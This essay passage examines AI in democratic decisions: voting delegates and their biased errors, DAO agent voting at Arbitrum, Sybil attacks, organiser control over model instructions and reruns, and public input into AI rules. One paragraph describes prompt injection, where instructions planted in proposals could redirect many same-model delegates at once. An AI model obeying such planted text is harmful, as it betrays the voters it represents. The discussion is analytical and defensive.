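Newer models still make uneven errors. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how Americans voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, they gave each model the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of each of 5,141 survey respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were both right about 85 percent of the time. Ideology alone would probably predict many of these votes, since the study included only people who chose one of the two main candidates.

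The table shows how far the predicted Democratic share was from what each group reported, in percentage points:

| Group, 2020 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | −3.1 | +1.4 |
| Men | −10.6 | −2.7 |
| Women | +3.5 | +4.9 |
| High school education or less | −10.8 | −6.3 |
| Native American voters | +13.5 | +13.6 |
| Black voters | Within 1 | Within 1 |

The Native American figures are the least certain, because they come from only 89 people. The estimated errors for men and less educated voters are more reliable, and they went in the same direction in all three elections. The models exaggerate real differences between groups. Men and women in the 2020 sample differed by five or six points, but Claude predicted a gap of about 20.

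Leaving gender out of the profile cut Claude's largest error for either gender by 42 percent. Leaving race out had the opposite effect, and Claude's prediction for Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low. Organisers therefore can't assume that giving a model less personal information will make it fairer. Telling Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial community also backfired for Native American voters, raising its error from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

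A delegate could do better than these simulations because its owner can give it more information. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes such delegates, cites evidence that models become more accurate and less biased when given more personal context. But Gudiño and colleagues point out that some people produce much more of the text and video that could train a twin than others do. People who stay out of politics have probably written the least about it, so delegates may have the least information about the people who most need them.

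### A more accurate delegate can get the result wrong

Suppose 520 of 1,000 people favour a plan, and each person has a delegate. If the delegates misread 10 percent of the people on each side, the plan gets 468 votes from supporters' delegates and 48 from opponents' delegates. It passes with 516 votes, or 51.6 percent. If the delegates misread 10 percent of the supporters and none of the opponents, the plan gets only 468 votes, or 46.8 percent, and fails.

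The delegates that get the result wrong are more accurate than the others, because they are right about 948 people rather than 900. Delegates that misread just 21 supporters would still defeat the plan, despite being 97.9 percent accurate.

Independent errors that are equally common on both sides matter less as the population grows. With 1,000 people, the plan would lose by chance about 4 percent of the time, and with a million, almost never. But a bias against supporters would reduce the vote for the plan to 46.8 percent in a population of any size.

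This matters because many delegates may be copies of one model. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, including most of those it got wrong, so asking it again and taking the majority answer did not help. Its overall error of 3.1 points for 2020 would turn a 52 percent majority into 48.9 percent.

### AI voters in DAOs

DAOs were an obvious place to try AI voting because they record their votes publicly and few members take part. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. They told it to choose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth, rather than represent any particular member. The AI chose the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter.

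Most of these were easy to predict, because the winning option received an average of 94 percent of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60 percent or less, the AI matched the result only 54.2 percent of the time. Matching the result is also a poor test of a delegate, because a delegate whose owner disagrees with most other members should often vote for the losing side.

A real deployment at Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, shows more about how people use delegates. In September 2024 its DAO lent the votes of 7 million of its tokens to a pool run by the project Event Horizon, in which members with few tokens would decide together how the pool voted. A member in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* recalled a forecast of more than 2,600 voters. Event Horizon's *The mission* reports an average of 10 to 15 voters per proposal over the first six months. With 15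 voters, a majority of eight could direct the votes of tokens worth about $3.5 million.

Event Horizon concluded that extra voting power did not make up for the hours of reading each decision took, so it introduced AI agents. A user answers a few questions in under two minutes. The agent then reads each proposal and the forum debate about it, votes, and gives its reasons. The user can see the agent's vote in advance and change it. The number of users rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks.

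Event Horizon asks whether people would prefer 10 humans voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences 90 percent of the time. It sees no meaningful difference between a person casting a vote and their agent casting it. The 90 percent figure is hypothetical, and even at that rate the agents could reverse a close vote if their errors mostly favoured one side. The rise in users also measures something different from the earlier voter counts, because an agent that votes every week counts as a regular participant even if its owner has forgotten about it.

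The DAO had not approved the change. In May 2025 L2BEAT, one of the DAO's delegates, proposed a vote on whether to keep, reduce or end the pool's voting power. In the discussion, *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, another delegate asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that barely 18 people had voted in December. Most objections were to the lack of approval and the size of the pool, but several critics liked the experiment itself.

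The pool's users voted 189 to 25 to cut its power to 100,000 tokens, with a few votes for other options. It is unclear how many of those votes came from people who had considered the question and how many from agents acting alone. The DAO chose the same option, and according to an update in the same thread, 6.9 million tokens were going back to its treasury.

### When a prediction is better than silence

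A fair comparison sets delegates against votes that many people skip, as well as against votes in which everyone takes part. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 adults vote on a plan, and 60 percent of them favour it. Only 45 percent of the other 800 favour it, so the plan has 480 supporters in the whole town, which is less than half. If only the 200 votes are counted, the plan passes with 60 percent. If delegates vote for the absent 800 and misread 10 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents, the plan gets 488 votes out of 1,000 and fails, as it would if everyone voted.

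The delegates would still be the better guide to opinion in this town even if they overstated support among the absent by 14 points. But an overstatement of 2.6 points would be enough to wrongly pass the plan. The delegates are therefore more useful for warning a council that the people who turned up are unrepresentative than for deciding a close vote.

Nobody knows how large the error would be for people who abstain. Qi and colleagues left out non-voters because they had no votes to check, and Gudiño and colleagues' participants had all volunteered. Researchers could recruit people who never take part, give each a delegate, and later pay them to study the same questions and cast their own votes.

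The town could also ask a random sample of abstainers. This works well when the sample is large enough, and the Brazilian study suggests that models help most when it is small. The choices of 13 volunteers explained about 30 percent of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample had 67 volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

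### What a delegate leaves out

In *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence*, Alnemr and Weymouth discuss a more basic objection to Hidalgo's proposal. Alnemr, a political scientist, argues that people would hand over their vote and also the thinking and listening through which they reach a decision. In the British virtual assembly that used the Habermas Machine, for example, support for reducing the prison population rose by 15 points. Delegates that had learned the members' opinions beforehand would have missed that change.

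However, people who ignore a consultation are not deliberating about it either, so the objection is stronger against delegates that replace meetings than against those that represent people who would have stayed at home. It would also weaken if checking a delegate's vote made its owner curious about the subject, but having a delegate could just as easily convince people who used to vote themselves that they no longer need to attend.

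A delegate's owner can also end up consenting in name only. Event Horizon compares its users to emperors and their agents to consuls, who represent the emperor's interests "until told otherwise". If a delegate gets 10 votes in 100 wrong and its owner checks one vote in ten, the owner will catch about one mistake. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that owners who trust their agents too much may fail to notice when circumstances change.

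A delegate could ask its owner about the votes it is least sure of, but it would need a good way to identify them. Checking whether it gives the same answer several times is not enough, because Claude repeated its mistakes consistently. It would be simpler to let the delegate's authority expire after a few months unless the owner renews it. This would leave fewer participants, but they would be people who still wanted a delegate.

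Owners also need to decide whether a delegate should vote as they would or act as a trustee, voting for what it judges to be in their long-term interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) shows that the same profile can produce different votes under these two instructions. Suppose a driver opposes a fuel tax that would pay for a bus route she will need when she is older. A trustee might vote for the tax. She may be glad of that later, but counting the vote as her opinion today would be misleading.

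Delegates may also have to read text written to influence them. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. Such instructions can amplify one view, suppress another or redirect a group's consensus. One planted sentence might change the votes of 10,000 delegates if they all use the same model and read the same proposal, whereas deceiving 10,000 people usually takes more effort.

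### When participation is cheap to fake

Delegates make it easier for people to take part, but the same tools also make it easier to create fake participants. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. Event Horizon suffered one because its identity check was too easy to pass. It then blocked connections that hide a user's location, limited the number of agents from one place, and gave itself the power to shut down suspicious groups of accounts. It admits that it still cannot be certain that each agent belongs to a different person.

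It also argues that the pool becomes safer as honest users join. An attacker needs 151 fake agents to outvote 150 honest ones, and 1,001 to outvote 1,000. But setting up an agent by hand takes two minutes, so 151 would take about five hours and 1,001 about 33. A program could answer the questions faster, so the protection depends mainly on the identity checks.

Petitions and public comments have a similar weakness. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper by drafting laws, organising the collection of signatures and tailoring messages to individual voters. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers flood online forums in support of mass deportation, and voters approve it. The scenario is fictional, so it doesn't show how likely this outcome is.

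Making petitions easier to write could also help a small group without lawyers draft a sound proposal. But officials have treated large numbers of signatures or comments partly as a sign that many people cared enough to make an effort. A thousand different, well-written letters are weaker evidence of this when one person can produce them in an afternoon. If officials rank the themes in a consultation by how many responses raise them, invented letters could also push a real objection further down the list.

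One response is proof of personhood, which Buterin suggested for DAOs. Ideally, it would confirm that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. A state identity card, like the one Estonians use to vote online, can confirm that accounts belong to different people, but it usually reveals their names to whoever runs the check. Proof of personhood would not stop 5,000 real people from submitting letters that a model wrote for them, or from renting out their accounts. It could also exclude people who lack the right documents or are afraid to register, and these may include some of the abstainers that delegates were supposed to help.

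How carefully a council needs to check that commenters are real depends on how it uses their comments. A warning that fire engines cannot reach a care home is worth investigating even if a fake account sent it, because the council can check the street. A count of supporters is of little use unless the supporters are real. To get such a count, the council can draw names from the population register and invite only those people to answer, which keeps fake accounts out.

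## Who controls an AI-mediated decision?

Drawing names from the population register keeps fake accounts out of a consultation, but it also lets the council control who takes part. The organisers of an AI-mediated decision hold several other such powers, and participants seldom see anyone use them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is already part of political life, so what matters is how people engage with it and "on whose terms".

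### Six points of control

In the town that is thinking of closing its main street to cars, six powers shape the result:

| Point of control | Who holds it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the model | A software company | New: an update can alter every summary |
| Writing the instructions | The company or council staff | New: one sentence can change the result |
| Framing the question | The council | Little |
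| Selecting participants | The council | Little, unless AI delegates vote |
| Seeing the raw comments | Council staff, perhaps the company | Fewer people may read them |
| Deciding what to do with the result | Councillors | Nothing |

Private operators ran voting platforms before AI, and the Five Star Movement was once unable to get its own membership list from the operator of its platform. Anyone with the ballots can repeat a vote count, but if a company updates its language model between the draft summary and the final one, nobody in the town hall may be able to tell what changed.

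The instructions matter just as much. Asking the AI to "Write a statement that as many people as possible can accept" will probably lead to closing the street on Sundays. Asking it to "Describe the main disagreement and each side's reasons" will produce a very different document from the same comments. Both instructions are reasonable, and choosing between them is a political decision that can look like a technical setting. Pournaras and colleagues note that no established science determines what goal such systems should pursue.

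An organiser can also rerun the model until it produces a convenient summary. If one run in twenty makes an unpopular plan look popular, a single run will mislead the council 5 percent of the time. An organiser who runs it 45 times has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one such summary, and can discard the rest. The organiser could in theory do the same with 45 human mediators, but that would be expensive, and any of the mediators could later report what happened. One easy precaution is to publish the model version and the instructions before the comments arrive, and to use the first result.

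Control over the final decision affects how useful the other five are. An official who can ignore a consultation has little reason to rig it. If the law required the council to carry out the result, developers and shop owners would have much more to gain from influencing the question or the instructions. DAOs already have this problem, since their votes trigger payments automatically and are therefore worth buying. Reformers who strengthen uptake need to protect the earlier stages at the same time.

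### Public advice on the companies' own rules

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave, while keeping control of nearly every stage. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited roughly 1,000 American adults to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. The result was a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers.

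Participants used Polis, the software behind vTaiwan. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical person voted on about one statement in thirty. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements that had support across the opinion groups, and rewrote them in the form that training required. This selection favoured rules that almost everyone liked. For example, people disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final rules included neither position.

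About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one small model on each document. The two were about equally capable and helpful, and the model trained on the public's version showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. Both were research models. The clearest effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company had no obligation to adopt any of the public's principles. In January 2026 it published a far longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

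In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI, and said that the results would not bind its decisions, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The ten winners produced prototypes and findings about how to consult people, but did not set rules for a released model.

OpenAI's "collective alignment" work, published in August 2025, came closer to that. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised the document in some places where the two differed. It rejected other changes that participants favoured, such as letting models write political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

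The OpenAI exercise is better evidence of influence than Anthropic's single principle, because the Model Spec recorded OpenAI's position beforehand and the company explained some of its refusals. But the exercise changed a written document, which a model may not follow perfectly. In both cases the company chose the questions, recruited the participants and decided what to keep, much as Facebook had done with its user votes.

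A fair argument for leaving the final decision with the company is that it is answerable for what its products do, while a thousand people recruited for a survey have no mandate to accept risks for everyone else. This supports giving the company a veto if it publishes its reasons, but not letting it choose every question as well.

### Albania's AI minister

Governments can keep the same powers while appearing to hand them over. On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Diella's task was to assess each bid for a public contract independently and objectively, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama planned to transfer procurement decisions to Diella gradually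 and promised that all public money going through tenders would be "100% legible", as IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported.

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The national information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The state therefore depends on two foreign companies for part of the system.

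The legal status of Diella's ministerial title was unclear from the start. When journalists asked whether the appointment violated the constitution, Albania's president did not call it a ministerial post. The president had given Rama the mandate to form a government, and analysts quoted in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* said this gave Rama authority over Diella's "creation and functioning". DW reports that Rama is directly responsible for Diella. When parliament met on 18 September, an avatar in traditional costume told members "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

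Diella's powers are much smaller than the announcement suggested. The Albanian Government says the competent commission will still make the final decision on a tender, using information from Diella. This information could save officials a lot of time, since the country runs thousands of procurements a year. But in August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as tasks Diella would eventually help with. The government had said Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

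In November 2026 Rama told parents and grandparents that they could talk to Diella to find a service on e-Albania and fill in the forms, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*. Nineteen services had become easier to use. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reported that later that month the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video. Helping with forms gives the software no authority over a contract, though the help may well be useful to many people.

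Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI itself. In December 2025 they announced measures against eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director. They allege that officials and two businessmen chose the winners of tenders in advance and inflated the contracts' value. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that 19 tenders are under investigation, worth up to about 59 million euros in total. Police arrested one of the businessmen in France in July 2026 and the other in Albania in August. A court approved the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had asked for.

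No court has established that the allegations are true, and no one had been indicted as of August. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone corrupted the software. But it shows that an honest evaluator might achieve little on its own. For example, officials might set a ceiling of 1.6 million euros for a contract worth 1 million. A favoured company bids 1.55 million, and threats persuade its two competitors to withdraw. Even a perfectly impartial model would award the contract to the only remaining bidder and report no problem with the bid.

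A model with access to more information could do better by comparing the price ceiling with prices paid elsewhere and detecting that certain competitors keep withdrawing. But AKSHI ran some of the tenders as state secrets, so somebody with authority would have to let an outside investigator see the data and act on the warning. A Facebook comment, quoted by Tirana Times when Rama announced the appointment, described another danger: "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." The law needs to name a person who can be held responsible, because a chatbot cannot resign or go to prison.

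### Do these tools sideline parties and unions?

Some critics object to AI-mediated decisions even when nobody is corrupt. They call the approach technosolutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's word for the belief that technology can solve social problems. In their view, consultants and AI companies describe democracy's troubles as problems of scale, translation or moderation because they can sell products to address them. The products then involve people in politics individually. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, for instance, never had to answer one another, and they agreed on a statement without gaining allies.

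A related argument is that people accept losing and keep to the rules if they have a reasonable hope of winning next time. For that, they need organisations that will still be there, such as parties, unions and religious groups, which also teach their members to trade one goal against another. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, breaks up when its work is done, and a consultation website may never bring its users together.

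ISAIAH is a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centres, churches, rural groups and 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022, the group's progressive Christians were furious, while many of its Muslim and rural members supported the ruling. The leaders negotiated and kept the coalition together, and the following year it helped win a large package of social laws in a state senate with a one-seat majority. Its organisers had been meeting for four hours every second Monday. Polis could have quickly shown that the members disagreed about abortion and agreed about child care, but it could not have replaced the years of working together that made them willing to stay.

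The best reply is that many people do not belong to a group like this, and organised groups also have faults. Robert Michels found that a few leaders ran the socialist parties of his day, and Porto Alegre's experienced councillors voted to abolish their own term limits. A lottery can reach a shop worker whom no union or party has contacted. It also need not compete with parties, since Irish politicians still had to approve the amendments that came from the assemblies.

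Organisations can use the tools too. A union with forty branches could have a model draft a common pay claim from what its members write, and its elected committee could choose the model, set the question and take the claim to the employer. Some of the critics accept this. Their objection is therefore stronger when a government or company buys the tool and invites people to take part as individuals than when an existing group runs it.

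### Making people costly to ignore

Peixoto shares much of this criticism but wants AI to help organisers. Peixoto argues that finding common ground among thousands of people achieves little if officials can safely ignore it. Under this proposal, people would first deliberate about what they want, and AI would then help them press for it together.

Peixoto describes three possible tools. One would search legislative calendars, news and lobbying records for moments when pressure could matter most. It might predict, for example, that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32 to 47 percent. Another would record calls, donations and visits so that people could see others doing their share. A third would look for unlikely allies, such as campaigners for affordable food and environmentalists worried about waste, who might both want to reform farm subsidies.

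Organising a bill's supporters could change a legislator's position. In a hypothetical district, 20,000 people support a bill, but only 2 percent of them care enough to change their vote over it. The 2,000 opponents feel more strongly, and 40 percent of them would change theirs. Supporting the bill would gain the legislator 400 votes and lose her 800. If organisers raised the supporters' share to 5 percent, she would gain 1,000 votes and lose 800, which would give her a reason to support the bill.

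The bill's opponents can buy the same software. If they mobilised 55 percent of their people instead of 40, they would have 1,100 votes and she would go back to opposing the bill. But there are only 2,000 of them, while the supporters have 19,000 people they have not yet mobilised. Better organising tools may therefore help a large, indifferent majority more than a small, committed minority, provided both can afford them.

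Peixoto doubts that access will be equal, and expects those who feel threatened by organised citizens to use such tools first and more effectively. The British government already has one, called Parlex, which predicts how members of parliament will respond to a proposed policy. Pressure that is easy to generate may also lose its effect, because a legislator who suspects that software made half the calls will take all of them less seriously.

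Each person's contribution would still be small. In Peixoto's example, 5,000 calls raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points, so one call changes the outcome about once in 33,000 times. The shared record matters because people are more willing to do something small when they know thousands of others are doing it. But a list of who called, gave money or knocked on doors also makes those people legible, and a hostile government would find it useful.

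Peixoto's own historical example shows the danger. In the early 1960s, civil rights groups in the American South rented long-distance telephone lines at a fixed price. Activists could report violence without going through white operators, who often blocked their calls or listened in. The groups decided who could use the lines and which incidents to act on. They also correctly suspected that the FBI was listening. The lines were still worth having, but the groups knew what they risked, while someone who joins a campaign through an app may not know.

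Peixoto also worries that people who only follow an algorithm's prompts will never learn to organise, and that the campaign will end when the prompts stop. The software should point out opportunities and leave tactics to the organisers. This would be slower, but people would still get the experience of organising that held ISAIAH together.

### Assemblies on AI itself

Audrey Tang, who took vTaiwan's results into the talks with Uber, wants the public to have more say over AI. In a television interview (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026), Tang said that every check on AI must be open and what AI does must be verifiable. Tang said some uses, such as translation, could speed up, while computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to uses known to be safe.

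People would still have to decide which uses count as safe, and opinion polls are a poor way to decide. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge different proposals. An assembly gives its members time to learn what a rule would do before they judge it.

Taiwan has tried this on a related subject. In March 2024, when Tang was digital minister, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who replied. They met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, and AI helped summarise what they said. The participants wanted online platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses, and a law passed that July included similar measures. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so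 this is better evidence that an assembly can shape a policy than that it can force one on an unwilling government.

Others want to work internationally. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) goes further and proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

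Independence would protect such an assembly from capture, but no one would be bound to carry out its decisions. In Ireland, parliament and referendums could turn an assembly's recommendations into law. A global assembly would need governments to pass laws or companies to sign enforceable commitments, and both would want influence in return. An assembly of 1,000 would also have only one member for about every eight million people, so a random draw would usually leave out a country as small as Albania.

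The assembly's supporters can reply that elected governments don't represent the whole world either, and that companies currently make many of these choices without public involvement. Even an advisory assembly could give governments a considered view that no company had paid for. A more practical first step would be for a few governments to agree in advance to respond to its recommendations.

### Remedies and what they leave open

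Open models address the problem of ownership. If the town uses a model that anyone can download, residents can run the same version with the same instructions and see whether they get a similar summary. They also need the comments, with personal details removed, and someone with the time and skill to check. An open model does not fix a loaded question, and the model with the fewest restrictions may not write the best summary.

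**Outside audits** can cover more of the process, including who got an invitation and how often the organisers ran the model. The auditor needs a record that the council cannot edit and the right to publish the findings, and should not depend on the council for its next contract. An audit of a decision has to include the people and contracts around the model. At AKSHI, an auditor who checked only the software would have missed everything that prosecutors allege.

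**Competing mediators** would protect against a single model's blind spots. The shop owners could choose one, a residents' group another and the council a third, each with its own instructions. If each mediator had a 30 percent chance of missing the warning about fire engines, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If they all used the same underlying model, the chance of all three missing it could be close to 30 percent.

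More mediators also give the council more summaries to choose from, which brings back the problem of running one model many times. The participants should therefore choose between the summaries, under a rule fixed beforehand, and the council should see every summary. *AI Referees Can Help* (Tang, 2026) proposes public "AI referees" to get people arguing online to spend less time taking sides and more time working out the facts. These referees would need the same care. People who distrust a referee's owner will probably see it as partisan, so each side may need a say in how it works.

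A **legal duty to respond** addresses the point of control that AI leaves unchanged. Agencies that agree to take part in Taiwan's Join platform have such a duty, and Join did much better than vTaiwan. For Peixoto, responsiveness means taking a result seriously even when it is politically inconvenient, and showing how it changed what the state did. A law could require the council to publish its position before the consultation, answer each main recommendation by a deadline, and report a year later on what it had done. A court could enforce the deadline without deciding whether the street should close.

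AI can help a council meet this duty by answering 1,000 residents individually, but it also makes the duty easier to evade, because a model can write 1,000 polite refusals that nobody at the town hall has read. The law should therefore require a named official to sign the reasons for the decision and say what evidence would change it. If residents show that a fire engine cannot reach the care home by any other road, that official has to answer them.
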